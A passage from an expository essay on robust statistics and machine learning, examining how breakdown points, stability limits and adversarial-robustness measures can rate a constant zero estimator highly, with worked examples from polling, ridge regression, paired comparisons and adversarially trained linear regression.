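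The median gives 501.55 for the raised sample and -498.45 for the lowered one. The zero estimator gives 0 for all three samples, and is exempt from the argument only because it isn't equivariant. The best possible score for an equivariant estimator is 1/2, which the median achieves.

Davies and Gather prove a more general version for other kinds of transformation. It requires a transformation that, when repeated, moves every possible parameter value arbitrarily far away. The highest possible breakdown point is then about (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest share of the data that such a transformation can leave unchanged. A shift changes every data point, so Δ is 0 and the limit is 1/2.

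For estimates of spread, the relevant transformations stretch the data around a point, and values at that point do not move. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives a sample of 11 values, five of which are 1.3, so the limit on the breakdown point is only 3/11. The median absolute deviation, a standard robust measure of spread, has a breakdown point of just 1/11. Changing one more value to 1.3 makes more than half of the values identical, and the measure drops to zero, which also counts as breakdown.

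Davies and Gather call the link between equivariance and breakdown fragile, even for simple shifts. If one of the copied values is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, where λ is the size of the shift, the two halves no longer match and the proof doesn't cover that sample. Their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) describes an equivariant estimator that searches for the pattern 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 and so finds the right half however large λ is. Rousseeuw isn't convinced that this matters, since breakdown concerns the worst case and one bad sample is enough to prove a limit. Hampel adds that such an estimator probably breaks down very easily once small errors in the values also count. That seems right for this example, where the estimator relies on a difference of 0.01. But Tyler points out that some ordinary robust estimators can also survive a majority of bad data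 if the bad values are more spread out than the good ones.

### Where the constant gets back in

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient recovers, from features such as age and dose. With parameters θ₀, θ₁, …, θ<sub>k</sub> and features x₁, …, x<sub>k</sub>, the probability of "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_0 + \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_k x_k)}}.$$

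The natural equivariance conditions are that swapping "yes" and "no" should reverse the sign of every parameter, and that changing the units or starting point of a feature should adjust the parameters to match. Davies and Gather note that the estimator that always sets every parameter to zero meets these conditions, because all-zero parameters stay the same under each of these changes. For the same reason, their theorem doesn't apply. This estimator is the zero model, which gives every patient a 50% chance of recovery and has a breakdown point of 1.

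They also offer a less trivial estimator than a constant. It minimizes the squared prediction error plus a small penalty that keeps the parameters from growing without limit. For typical data its breakdown point is 1 − k/n, so with 100 patients (n) and two features (k) it breaks down only when 98 records are bad. The breakdown point is 98% for this estimator and 100% for the zero model, so it is of little use for choosing between them.

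Correlation has the same problem. Hampel had correlation in mind when defining the breakdown point, and considers it a case without any equivariance. Davies and Gather reply that it has some, because reversing the direction of one variable should reverse the sign of the correlation. But an estimator that always returns 0 also meets this requirement, and it too has a breakdown point of 1.

Perhaps, then, we should go back to consistency and require that the estimate approach the truth as the sample grows. A referee proposed a test case. The task is to estimate the slope of a line through the origin from data in which two thirds of the points are at x = 0, where they carry no information about the slope, and one third are at x = 1. It would seem that corrupting the informative third must ruin any consistent estimator. Davies and Gather answered with ordinary least squares, clipped so that it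 never leaves the range from -n to n:

$$T = \max\{-n, \min\{n, T_{LS}\}\},$$

where T<sub>LS</sub> is the least-squares slope. As the sample grows, the limits move out past the true slope and stop mattering, so the estimator is consistent. But for any given n the estimate can't pass n, so its breakdown point is 1. With 99 points and a true slope of 2, a single absurd value can push the estimate to 99, and the score is still perfect.

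According to the rejoinder, consistency fails here because it constrains an estimator only at distributions that belong to the model, which are a small fraction of all possible distributions. Corrupted data lies outside the model, where consistency places no limits on the estimator. Equivariance applies to every data set, clean or corrupt. For example, adding 5x to every y must raise the estimated slope by 5, and an estimator confined to a fixed range cannot always do that. This also explains why Fisher consistency was enough in Hampel's problem. The influence function concerns only distributions very close to the model, so a condition on the model itself strongly constrains it.

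### Attempts to redefine breakdown

Hampel objects to the clipped estimator as a play with infinities, since its limits are harmless only because they grow with the sample. Xuming He considers it legitimate mathematics that violates the spirit of the breakdown point, and is suspicious of any claim to have reached a breakdown point of 1. He also suggests that a classifier could be said to break down when it does no better than a random guess. By that standard, a classifier that gives everyone a 50% chance has broken down even on uncorrupted data.

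Tyler and Oja consider changing the definition so that an estimator also breaks down if bad data can drive it to the edge of the range of values it can take. A constant can take only one value, so it is always at the edge, and its breakdown point would fall from 1 to 0. Clipped least squares would break down with one bad value, which can push it to n or -n. *Multivariate MM-estimators with auxiliary Scale for Linear Models with Structured Covariance Matrices* (2025) instead defines breakdown as sending the estimate to the boundary of the parameter space, which is the set of values the parameter could have. If the parameter can be any number, 0 is not near that boundary, so the zero estimator's breakdown point is still 1.

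Genton and Lucas define breakdown as the point at which the estimate no longer carries information about the clean data. Their main example is a time series in which each value is θ times the previous value plus fresh noise, with θ between -1 and 1. If a share p of the values have outliers of size ζ added, half of them upward and half downward, the least-squares estimate of θ tends to

$$\frac{\theta}{1 + p(1-\theta^2)\zeta^2}.$$

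With θ = 0.9 and p = 5%, outliers of size 10 reduce the estimate to 0.46, and outliers of size 100 reduce it to less than 0.01. The outliers have in effect turned a working estimator into the zero estimator. Under the usual definition this does not count as a failure, because 0 is in the middle of the range and not infinitely far away.

Davies and Gather give a counterexample to this definition too in the rejoinder. They add a tiny term to the clipped estimator, the average sine of the data values divided by n. The estimate then always varies a little with the clean data, and its breakdown point goes back to 1. Genton and Lucas admit that such counterexamples exist but consider them increasingly contrived.

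The more serious objection in the rejoinder is that an estimator can be uninformative but harmless. German law requires insurers to use specified life expectancies. Suppose the figure for men is 75, regardless of the data. Genton and Lucas's definition gives this constant a breakdown point of 0, but Davies and Gather argue that insurers can use it without serious harm. A required figure of 65 would be ruinous, because it is much further from how long men actually live. This is a good example, but their own preferred definition doesn't distinguish between the two figures either, since it gives both a breakdown point of 1.

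Davies and Gather concede that they have not proved that breakdown needs equivariance. They claim that in every case they know of with little or no equivariance, either an estimator can reach a breakdown point of 1, or "breakdown" is the wrong word for what happens, or the definition is faulty. Rousseeuw agrees that equivariance is important for getting upper limits below 1 on the breakdown point.

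### How much equivariance to require

A requirement that is too strong also excludes good estimators. In a table with one row per person and one column per measurement, statisticians traditionally assumed that each row is either entirely good or entirely bad. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) reviews methods for when individual cells are wrong. If 5% of the cells are bad, independently of each other, 51% of the rows contain at least one bad cell when there are 14 columns. With 70 columns, 97% do, so a method that discards every row with an error would keep only 3% of the rows.

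Requiring the estimated centre to rotate with the data is a mistake in this setting. Hubert and colleagues show that any estimator with that property has a breakdown point of at most about 1/d for d columns, so with ten columns, bad values in 10% of each column are enough to break it down. Changing one cell in each row can move all the data onto a distant plane, which moves the estimate too. Taking the median of each column separately avoids this and keeps a breakdown point of about 1/2. The column medians don't rotate with the data, but they still shift with it, so statisticians can drop the rotation requirement and still rule out the constant estimator. In 2005, Hampel had already recommended giving up exact equivariance because gross errors often affect single coordinates.

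When a regression has very many features, statisticians often add a penalty that pulls the parameters toward zero, and the resulting estimator generally isn't equivariant. *Robust Penalized Estimators for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2023) proposes estimators of this kind and, citing Davies and Gather, calls the breakdown point "rather vacuous" for them. The paper adds that a high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays within fixed bounds, and a small share of bad data can still move it far within them.

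## Stability as a limit on an estimator, and its price in error

We can limit how far one data point may move an estimate, instead of excluding the constant model, and measure how much error each limit adds. The estimator that always returns zero meets even the strictest limit, but with the largest increase in error.

### Why people want stable learning rules

A learning rule turns training examples into a function that makes predictions. Its training error, the error on those examples, is easy to measure, but users care about its test error, the error on new examples. A rule that memorizes its examples has zero training error but may still do badly on new ones. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, showed that a sufficiently stable rule cannot have a large gap between its training error and its test error.

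A training example differs from a new one only in that the rule has seen it. If deleting the example would hardly change the predictions, then having seen it makes little difference, and the error on it is close to the error on a new example. Bousquet and Elisseeff call a rule uniformly stable with parameter β if deleting any one example from any training set changes the loss (the error on a single input) by at most β, whatever the input. The expected gap between test and training error is then at most 2β. For n examples and losses between 0 and M, they also prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

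$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term allows for an unlucky sample. It contains β multiplied by n, so the bound is tight only if β falls about as fast as 1/n. With 10,000 examples, M = 1 and 95% confidence, a β of 0.0001 limits the gap to about 0.06. A β of 0.01 gives a limit of almost 5, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1.

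A rule that ignores its training data has β = 0, and the limit on the gap between its training error and its error on new examples is 0.012, the smallest this formula allows. If the rule is wrong on half of the training examples, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 51.2% of new ones. The theorem limits only this gap, so a rule can satisfy it perfectly while both errors are large.

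Classifiers need a modified definition of stability. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, deleting a training example either changes no answer or changes the loss on some input by 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that β can then only be 0 or 1, and that 0 means the rule always returns the same function. They therefore study classifiers that output a number whose sign gives the class, and count an output as partly wrong if it has the right sign but is too close to zero. This allows values of β between 0 and 1. It also gives the zero model a training error of 1, since an output of exactly 0 counts as completely wrong.

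Stability alone does not make a rule accurate. According to *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2010 that a problem is learnable exactly when some rule is both stable and close to the lowest possible training error. Learnable here means that some rule's test error approaches the best achievable as the data grows, whatever the distribution of the data. The constant rule is stable, but its training error is usually not close to the lowest possible.

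The two conditions conflict in small samples. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that a stable rule must make training errors that a rule built only to minimize them would avoid. These extra errors must shrink toward zero as the data grows. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) concludes that designers may need rules that don't minimize training error exactly, but that they never need to look beyond rules whose training error approaches the minimum.

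### How ridge regression becomes stable

Ridge regression is a standard way to make a linear model more stable. It minimizes the mean squared training error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared parameters. With a single feature x and no intercept, the fitted slope is

$$\theta = \frac{\text{mean of } xy}{\text{mean of } x^2 + \lambda}.$$

Suppose we have 100 examples, with x always 1 or -1 and y between -3 and 3, and the slope without a penalty is 2. The ridge slope is then 2/(1 + λ). Replacing one example changes the mean of xy by at most 0.06, and therefore changes the slope by at most 0.06/(1 + λ).

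| Penalty λ | Slope | Largest change from one example | Added training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 3.24 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 3.92 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In this example, ridge regression shrinks the slope and its sensitivity by the same factor. It becomes more stable only through this shrinking, which in the limit produces the zero model.

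Bousquet and Elisseeff prove a similar result for a large family of penalized methods. The stability parameter β is at most σ²κ²/(2λn), where σ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the prediction and κ² limits the size of the inputs. The squared size of the fitted parameters is at most B/λ, where B is the largest loss possible for a prediction of 0. The second limit holds because the zero model has no penalty, so its average loss plus penalty is at most B. The fitted model minimizes this sum, so its penalty can't exceed B.

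When the data is noisy, a small penalty can reduce the test error as well as the sensitivity. But as the penalty grows, the stability bound keeps improving even after the test error starts to rise, so we can't use the bound to decide when to stop increasing the penalty.

### Two kinds of limit

Chakraborty and colleagues work out the smallest worst-case risk possible under each limit β. As β rises, more estimators qualify, so this risk falls or stays the same. Their β measures movement in the estimate, whereas Bousquet and Elisseeff's parameter measures movement in the loss.

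Two kinds of stability limit how much an estimate can change when the data change. Worst-case stability requires that replacing any one point in any data set moves the estimate by at most β. Average-case stability takes any data set of n + 1 points and compares the estimate after deleting one point with the estimate after deleting another. The difference, averaged over all pairs of points, must be at most β.

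Suppose 100 of 101 values are 0 and the last is 1000. Deleting the large value gives a mean of 0, and deleting any other gives a mean of 10. The largest difference between two of these means is 10, but most pairs of deletions don't include the large value, so the average difference is only about 0.2. Average-case stability is also easier to obtain in practice. Bagging, which averages a method's results over many random resamples of the data, achieves it in fairly general settings.

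### The two-point bound

The main tool for worst-case stability is a short argument about two situations whose correct answers are a distance D apart. Suppose their data sets differ in k points. We can turn one data set into the other with k replacements, each of which moves the estimate by at most β, so the two estimates are at most kβ apart. The distance between the correct answers can't exceed the sum of the steps that connect them through the estimates:

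$$D \le \text{error in the first} + k\beta + \text{error in the second}.$$

The two errors therefore add up to at least D − kβ, so at least one of them is (D − kβ)/2 or more. With random data, the same argument applies to expected errors, and k becomes the expected number of points that differ.

The pollster collects 100 ratings between -1 and 1. If everyone in one population answers 1 and everyone in another answers -1, the correct values are 2 apart and all 100 ratings differ. If β is 0.01, the pollster's two estimates can be at most 1 apart, so the error is at least 0.5 in one of the populations.

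The error here comes entirely from the stability limit, which stops the estimate from changing enough between the two cases. The cases are easy to distinguish, since one has 100 answers of 1 and the other has 100 answers of -1. In classical lower bounds of this type, which go back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, the error arises because the data is not enough to reliably distinguish the situations being compared.

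### The price for 100 ratings

For n values between -r and r, Chakraborty and colleagues found the smallest possible worst-case risk exactly. With n = 100 and r = 1, it is

$$\max\left\{(1 - 50\beta)^2,\ \tfrac{1}{121}\right\} \quad \text{for } \beta \le 0.02,$$

and it stays at 1/121, or about 0.008, for any higher limit. The first part is the square of the two-point bound, since (2 − 100β)/2 = 1 − 50β. The second part is the lowest worst-case risk that any estimator can reach, with or without a stability limit. To reach the minimum, the pollster can multiply the sample mean by 50β or by 10/11, whichever is smaller.

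| Limit β | Multiply the sample mean by | Worst-case risk | Typical miss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or more | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| 0.018 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 0.015 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A small increase in stability can also reduce worst-case error. Multiplying the sample mean by 10/11 lowers its sensitivity from 0.02 to about 0.018 and its worst-case risk from 0.01 to 0.008, because in a close vote the reduction in random error is larger than the added bias. Beyond that point, tightening the limit on sensitivity quickly increases the worst-case error. With a limit of 0.01, a sample of 75 votes in favour and 25 against gives an estimate of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

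When β = 0, all constant estimators meet the stability limit equally well, but their risks differ. An estimator that always reports c has a worst-case risk of (1 + |c|)², which is 1 for c = 0 and 2.89 for c = 0.7. The risk is lowest at c = 0 only because 0 is the middle of the scale.

The mean does much better than the median by this standard. If 51 people vote in favour (1) and 50 against (-1), the median is 1, and a single changed vote turns it into -1. The median's worst-case sensitivity is 2, about 100 times that of the mean. The median does better on gross-error sensitivity, because that measure covers only small amounts of bad data, not every possible data set.

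Privacy is one reason to accept a strict limit. Under differential privacy, changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, so a smaller ε means more privacy. A standard method adds random noise in proportion to β/ε, which increases the mean squared error by 2β²/ε². For the sample mean of 100 ratings, the increase is only 0.0008 when ε = 1, but it is 8 when ε = 0.01, much worse than always reporting 0. At ε = 0.01, the pollster can do better by shrinking the mean to a ninth of its size before adding noise, but the worst-case risk is still 0.89, so collecting the ratings gains little.

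### Sharp and gradual transitions

Missing the threshold multiplies the worst-case risk by a larger factor when the sample is larger. Halving the sample mean's sensitivity always gives a worst-case risk of 0.25 on this scale, while the unconstrained minimum falls as the sample grows. For 100 ratings, 0.25 is about 30 times the minimum. For 10,000 ratings, the minimum is about 0.0001, so 0.25 is about 2,500 times the minimum.

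Chakraborty and colleagues call this a sharp transition. If the limit is well above a threshold, the best estimator's error falls with the sample size as fast as it would without a limit. If the limit is well below the threshold, no estimator does better than a constant by more than a fixed factor. The transition is gradual if there is a wide range of limits between these two extremes. They studied four problems:

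| Quantity to estimate | Worst-case stability | Average-case stability | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of bounded data | sharp | sharp | similar |
| Mean of heavy-tailed data | gradual | sharp | different |
| Mean with few nonzero coordinates | sharp | sharp | similar |
| Height of an unknown curve at one point | gradual | sharp | different |

For bounded data, the average-case threshold is half the worst-case one. Even with 50 votes on each side, the least stable case, only about half of all pairs disagree. With 90 votes against 10, only about 18% do. The sample mean is therefore more stable when opinion is lopsided, so the best estimator under an average-case limit shrinks large means proportionally less than small ones, and the error grows more slowly just below the threshold.

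Heavy-tailed data contains rare but very large values. Suppose we have n = 10,000 values and know only that the average of the squared values is at most 1. A single extreme value can move the sample mean by any amount. If replacing one value must never move the estimate by more than β, the estimator has to ignore values larger in magnitude than some cutoff. Chakraborty and colleagues set the cutoff at nβ/2, since replacing a value of -nβ/2 with one of nβ/2 moves the mean by exactly β.

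The values that the estimator discards may be genuine. For example, suppose each value is 20 with probability 1/400 and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 0.05. With a limit of β = 0.001, the cutoff is 5, so the estimator discards every 20 and always returns 0. A looser limit raises the cutoff and recovers more of the mean, which is why the transition is gradual. Matching the unconstrained error rate requires a worst-case limit on the order of 0.01, compared with 0.0002 for the same number of values between -1 and 1.

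Under an average-case limit, the estimator can keep the values of 20. Only about 25 of the 10,000 values are 20, so most pairs of deletions involve two zeros and produce no difference, and the average difference is about 0.00001. The estimator still needs protection against data sets that are extreme overall, so Chakraborty and colleagues scale the mean down if the average size of the values is too large, which leaves the mean unchanged for typical data.

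The same thing happens with an unknown curve. The paper's estimator uses wavelets, but a simple local average shows the reason. Suppose a million noisy measurements are spread evenly along a curve of limited steepness. A good estimate of the height at one point averages the nearest 1% of the measurements, so each of these 10,000 has a weight of 0.0001. A worst-case limit ten times as strict would require a window covering 10% of the curve, which would blur the estimate and raise its squared error from around 0.0001 to around 0.01. But a randomly chosen measurement is inside the original window only 1% of the time, so its average effect is already 100 times smaller than its worst effect.

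In the remaining problem, each data point has many coordinates, such as the activity of thousands of genes, and only s of the d coordinates have a nonzero mean. A standard method shrinks every coordinate's sample mean by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. Its worst-case sensitivity grows with √d, because one data point can affect all d coordinates. Chakraborty and colleagues instead shrink by the size of the (s + 1)th largest sample mean, so at most s estimates are nonzero and the sensitivity grows only with √s. With 10,000 coordinates, four of which have nonzero means, their guarantee is about 18 times as strong as the standard method's. A good part of the error that stability seems to add can therefore come from the choice of estimator.

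All four problems have a sharp transition under average-case stability. Chakraborty and colleagues leave open whether this is always so.

### When the answer could be any number

These results all require the range of possible answers to be bounded. If the mean could be any number, the worst-case risk is infinite for every finite β, under both kinds of stability. For worst-case stability, this follows from the two-point bound. Two data sets of 100 values can differ in at most 100 points, but their correct answers can be arbitrarily far apart. Even with a loose limit of β = 1, two populations whose means are a million apart force an expected error of almost 500,000 in one of them.

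The zero estimator's worst-case risk is also infinite here, so the method no longer gives any reason to prefer a useful estimator to a constant. Requiring translation equivariance excludes the constant, but on unbounded data it also excludes every estimator with a finite limit on how far replacing one value can move the estimate. Adding 1,000 to each of 100 values must raise an equivariant estimate by 1,000, so if we replace the values one at a time, at least one replacement must move the estimate by 10 or more. We could have added any number, so this movement has no upper limit. A statistician who wants an estimator that is both useful and stable has to know in advance roughly where the answer lies, or settle for a weaker kind of stability.

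### Scores from paired comparisons

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in a practical setting in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. Their methods compute a score for each item from comparisons, such as chess results or judgments of which of two videos is better. They developed these methods for Tournesol, a platform whose users compare videos to guide its recommendations. Users often misclick, so a single comparison should have only a limited effect on the scores.

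One natural method assumes that comparisons have normally distributed noise, and adds a prior, an initial assumption that pulls all scores towards zero. This estimator is linear, so multiplying every comparison by 10 multiplies every score by 10. With two videos and standard settings, the winner's score is a third of the reported margin. If a user means to enter a margin of 3 but enters 300, the score is 100 instead of 1. A stronger prior would make that fraction smaller, but a large enough error could still move the score by any amount.

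Fageot and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If comparisons can take any real value, a linear estimator that is not always zero cannot have bounded sensitivity to a single comparison. Suppose that C comparisons give scores of total size s, and that changing one comparison can move the scores by at most L. Multiplying all the comparisons by t gives scores of size ts, and setting them all to 0 gives scores of 0. Going from one case to the other changes at most C comparisons, so ts can be at most CL. Because t can be as large as we like, s must be 0 for every set of comparisons, which means the estimator is the zero model.

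The solution is to restrict the comparisons. Tournesol's users choose from a fixed scale, and its method assumes that comparisons lie between -1 and 1. Fageot and colleagues prove that, for comparisons of size at most r and a prior with variance v, changing one comparison moves the scores by at most 4√2·rv. The guarantee disappears if either r or v grows without limit. Like the penalty in ridge regression, the prior also shrinks scores toward zero. An item compared with A others can have a score of at most 2Arv, so every score approaches zero as v does. In simulations with 500 items, a weak prior gave a slightly lower error than no prior.

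## Robustness as worst-case error, and when zero is the best answer

Chakraborty and colleagues measure each estimator's sensitivity and risk separately. An alternative is to use a single measure, the model's error against the truth under the worst perturbation allowed. This error is higher if the model changes its answer when it shouldn't, or if its answer was wrong to begin with. Constant models usually do badly on this measure, but if the perturbations are large enough, a constant can be the best model available.

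### Why a constant estimator is hard to rule out

Usually no single estimator has the smallest error for every possible truth. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, lists two ways to choose one. Statisticians can compare only estimators with some desirable property, such as equivariance, or they can keep all the estimators and choose by a weaker criterion, such as worst-case or average risk.

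The weakest criterion in common use is admissibility. An estimator is inadmissible if another estimator's risk is never higher, whatever the true value, and is lower for at least one possible value. This rules out some constant estimators. In the poll with ratings from -1 to 1, always reporting 40 is inadmissible because always reporting 1 is closer to every possible mean.

The zero estimator is admissible. Suppose the pollster collects 100 yes-or-no votes, coded as 1 and -1. If the population is evenly split, the true mean is 0 and the zero estimator has no error. A rival that is never worse must also have no error in that case, so it must report 0 for every sample the population could produce. An evenly split population could produce any sample of 100 votes, so the rival must always report 0, which makes it the zero estimator. By the same argument, an estimator that always reports 0.7 is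 also admissible, since it is exactly right when the true mean is 0.7. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 11* calls admissibility a weak property that does not guarantee a good estimator.

Worst-case risk is a stricter test. As the earlier figures showed, both of these constants do far worse on it than the sample mean.

### Robust accuracy and its two parts

For classifiers, the usual worst-case measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. The remaining share is the robust error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts:

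$$\text{robust error} = \text{ordinary error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The ordinary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across its decision boundary. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, and an adversary can change its answer on 25 of those 90, the robust error is 10% + 25% = 35%. The other ten images count as errors even if the adversary leaves them unchanged, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy.

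The table compares this classifier with a constant one and a more fragile one, on a task with ten equally common classes.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Fairly robust | 10% | 25% | 65% |
| Fragile | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The constant classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and it ranks first on that measure alone. But its ordinary error is 90%, which makes its total error much higher than that of the fairly robust classifier.

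Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case in which a constant classifier has the highest possible robust accuracy. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between negative and positive in narrow stripes. Suppose each stripe is 0.1 wide and a perturbation can move an input by up to 0.1. The Bayes classifier classifies every unperturbed input correctly, but an adversary can push any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust accuracy is 0. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust accuracy of 50%.

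No classifier can do better, because each input in a negative stripe has a partner 0.1 to its right in a positive stripe, and an adversary can turn either one into the other. A classifier can therefore be robustly right on at most one of the two. The example is artificial because its perturbations change the correct class, but it shows that a constant classifier can get the best possible worst-case score.

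### Accuracy under random noise

Noise, unlike an adversary, sometimes corrects a wrong answer by accident. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, relates three quantities. A is the accuracy without noise, A\* is the share of inputs on which noise leaves the output unchanged, and Ã is the accuracy with noise. For two classes,

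$$\tilde{A} = A\,A^* + (1 - A)(1 - A^*).$$

The first term counts right answers that the noise doesn't change. The second counts wrong answers that the noise flips, which makes them right because there are only two classes. The formula assumes that both classes are equally common, that the classifier predicts each of them equally often, and that the chance of a flip doesn't depend on the true class.

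With A = 0.9 and A\* = 0.8, the accuracy under noise is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, where the 0.02 comes from mistakes that the noise corrects by chance. An adversary who could flip the same share of the right answers would reduce the accuracy to 0.72, because they would have no reason to correct any mistakes.

More robustness can also lower accuracy. With two classes and A = 0.4, raising A\* from 0.8 to 1 lowers the accuracy under noise from 0.44 to 0.40. Such a classifier does worse than a coin toss, so making its answers more consistent preserves more wrong answers than right ones. Reversing every answer fixes this by raising A to 0.6. The same increase in A\* then raises the accuracy under noise from 0.56 to 0.60.

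The formula also implies that when noise flips more than half of the answers, the classifier that is more accurate without noise becomes the less accurate one. With A\* = 0.2, a classifier that is 90% accurate without noise is only 26% accurate with it, whereas one that is 60% accurate without noise is 44% accurate with it. This happens because the noise reverses most answers, and the better classifier has more correct answers to lose.

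Liu states the formula for any number of classes, but the proof in effect assumes that any wrong answer that changes becomes correct, which is true only for two classes. With ten classes, a wrong answer that changes usually becomes a different wrong answer. Suppose it is equally likely to become any of the other nine classes. A classifier with A = 0.4 and A\* = 0.8 is then right about 33% of the time under noise, and raising A\* to 1 increases this to 40%. Consistency helps here because 40% accuracy is well above chance for ten classes.

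### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst allowed perturbation of each training example. For deep networks, it is one of the most effective defences against such perturbations, but it is hard to analyze. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) studies it in linear models, where the solution can be worked out exactly.

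Take a model with a single feature x, an outcome y and a slope θ, so that the prediction is θx. An adversary who can move x by up to δ, the radius, can move the prediction by up to δ|θ|, and will move it away from y. Adversarial training therefore minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i - \theta x_i| + \delta|\theta|\big)^2.$$

The formula now has a penalty on the size of the slope in place of the adversary. With several features, the form of the penalty depends on which perturbations we allow. If each feature can change by up to δ, the penalty is δ times the sum of the parameters' absolute values. This closely resembles the lasso, a standard method that penalizes the same sum and sets many parameters to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost indistinguishable parameters on data with ten features from 442 diabetes patients.

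If we instead limit the perturbation's overall (Euclidean) length, adversarial training resembles ridge regression. But it reaches the zero model at a finite radius, while ridge parameters only approach zero as the penalty grows.

### The radius at which zero becomes optimal

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that setting all parameters to zero is optimal exactly when

$$\delta \ge \frac{\lVert X^\top y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert_1}.$$

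Here X is the table of features, with one row per example, and ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the outcomes. The numerator measures how strongly the features and outcomes vary together, using the same norm that limits the perturbation. For a single feature, the threshold is |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σ|yᵢ|.

We can see why by increasing the slope slightly from 0. If x and y usually have the same sign, the predictions move toward the outcomes, which reduces the squared error in proportion to Σxᵢyᵢ. But the adversary can now affect the predictions, which increases the squared error in proportion to δΣ|yᵢ|. If the increase is at least as large as the reduction, a small slope doesn't help, and neither does a larger one, because the error is a convex function of the slope and so can't rise and then fall.

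Suppose x and y are both (-2, -1, 1, 2), so a slope of 1 fits perfectly. Then Σxᵢyᵢ = 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10 and Σ|yᵢ| = 6, and the threshold is 10/6, or 5/3. Minimizing the worst-case error gives a slope of 1 up to a radius of 1.5, and

$$\theta = \frac{5 - 3\delta}{5 - 6\delta + 2\delta^2}$$

between 1.5 and 5/3.

| Radius δ | Best slope | Its error without perturbation | Its worst-case error | Worst-case error of slope 1 |
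|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.55 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 2.46 | 2.56 |
| 5/3 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.78 |

The worst-case error of the zero model is 2.5 at every radius. Up to a radius of 1.5, the perfect fit has a lower worst-case error, so adversarial training keeps it. The best slope then falls from 1 to 0 as the radius increases by only 11%, from 1.5 to 5/3. With a single data point, x = y = 1, the best slope jumps from 1 to 0 at a radius of 1.

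If the feature is unrelated to the outcome, the zero model is best even without an adversary. With the same x and y = (1, -2, 2, -1), Σxᵢyᵢ is 0, so the threshold is 0 and zero is the best slope at every radius.

### Is zero really the best response?

At a radius of 5/3, the adversary can shift an input by more than the average input size in the example, which is 1.5. It can turn an input of 1 into about -0.67. It makes sense for a model to rely less on a measurement that an adversary can distort this badly.

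Zero is the best model only among straight lines through the origin. A rule that predicts 0.5 for positive inputs and -0.5 for all others does better. At a radius of 5/3, the adversary can change the sign of the inputs 1 and -1, but not of 2 and -2. In the worst case, the rule misses each of the four outcomes by 1.5, so its error is 2.25, compared with 2.5 for the zero model. Without perturbation, its error is 1.25, half that of the zero model.

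Once the radius reaches 2, no rule of any kind beats the zero model. The adversary can then replace all four inputs with 0, so any rule must give all four the same answer. The best single answer is the mean outcome, which is 0 here. If the outcomes were centred on 7, the best constant would be 7, and the zero model would be a poor choice at any radius.

Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, solved the same problem for an unlimited amount of data. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most a given radius. If we measure error against the true linear relationship, without noise, the true parameters are optimal up to a radius of √(2/π), or about 0.80. Setting all parameters to zero is optimal from a radius of √(π/2), or about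 1.25. Between these radii, the best parameters are the true ones scaled down.

At a radius of 1, for example, the parameters that minimize worst-case error are half the true ones. Halving the parameters reduces the worst-case error by only 10%, but raises the error on unperturbed inputs from 0 to a quarter of the zero model's. The true parameters are probably the better choice unless you're confident that attacks of this size will happen.

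These thresholds are the same for any number of features, so when there are many features, a perturbation that is small compared with the input can make zero optimal. With 100 features, a typical input has a length of about 10, but a perturbation of length 1.25 is enough. This is because the prediction depends on only one direction in the space of inputs, and the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction. The adversary can put the whole perturbation there.

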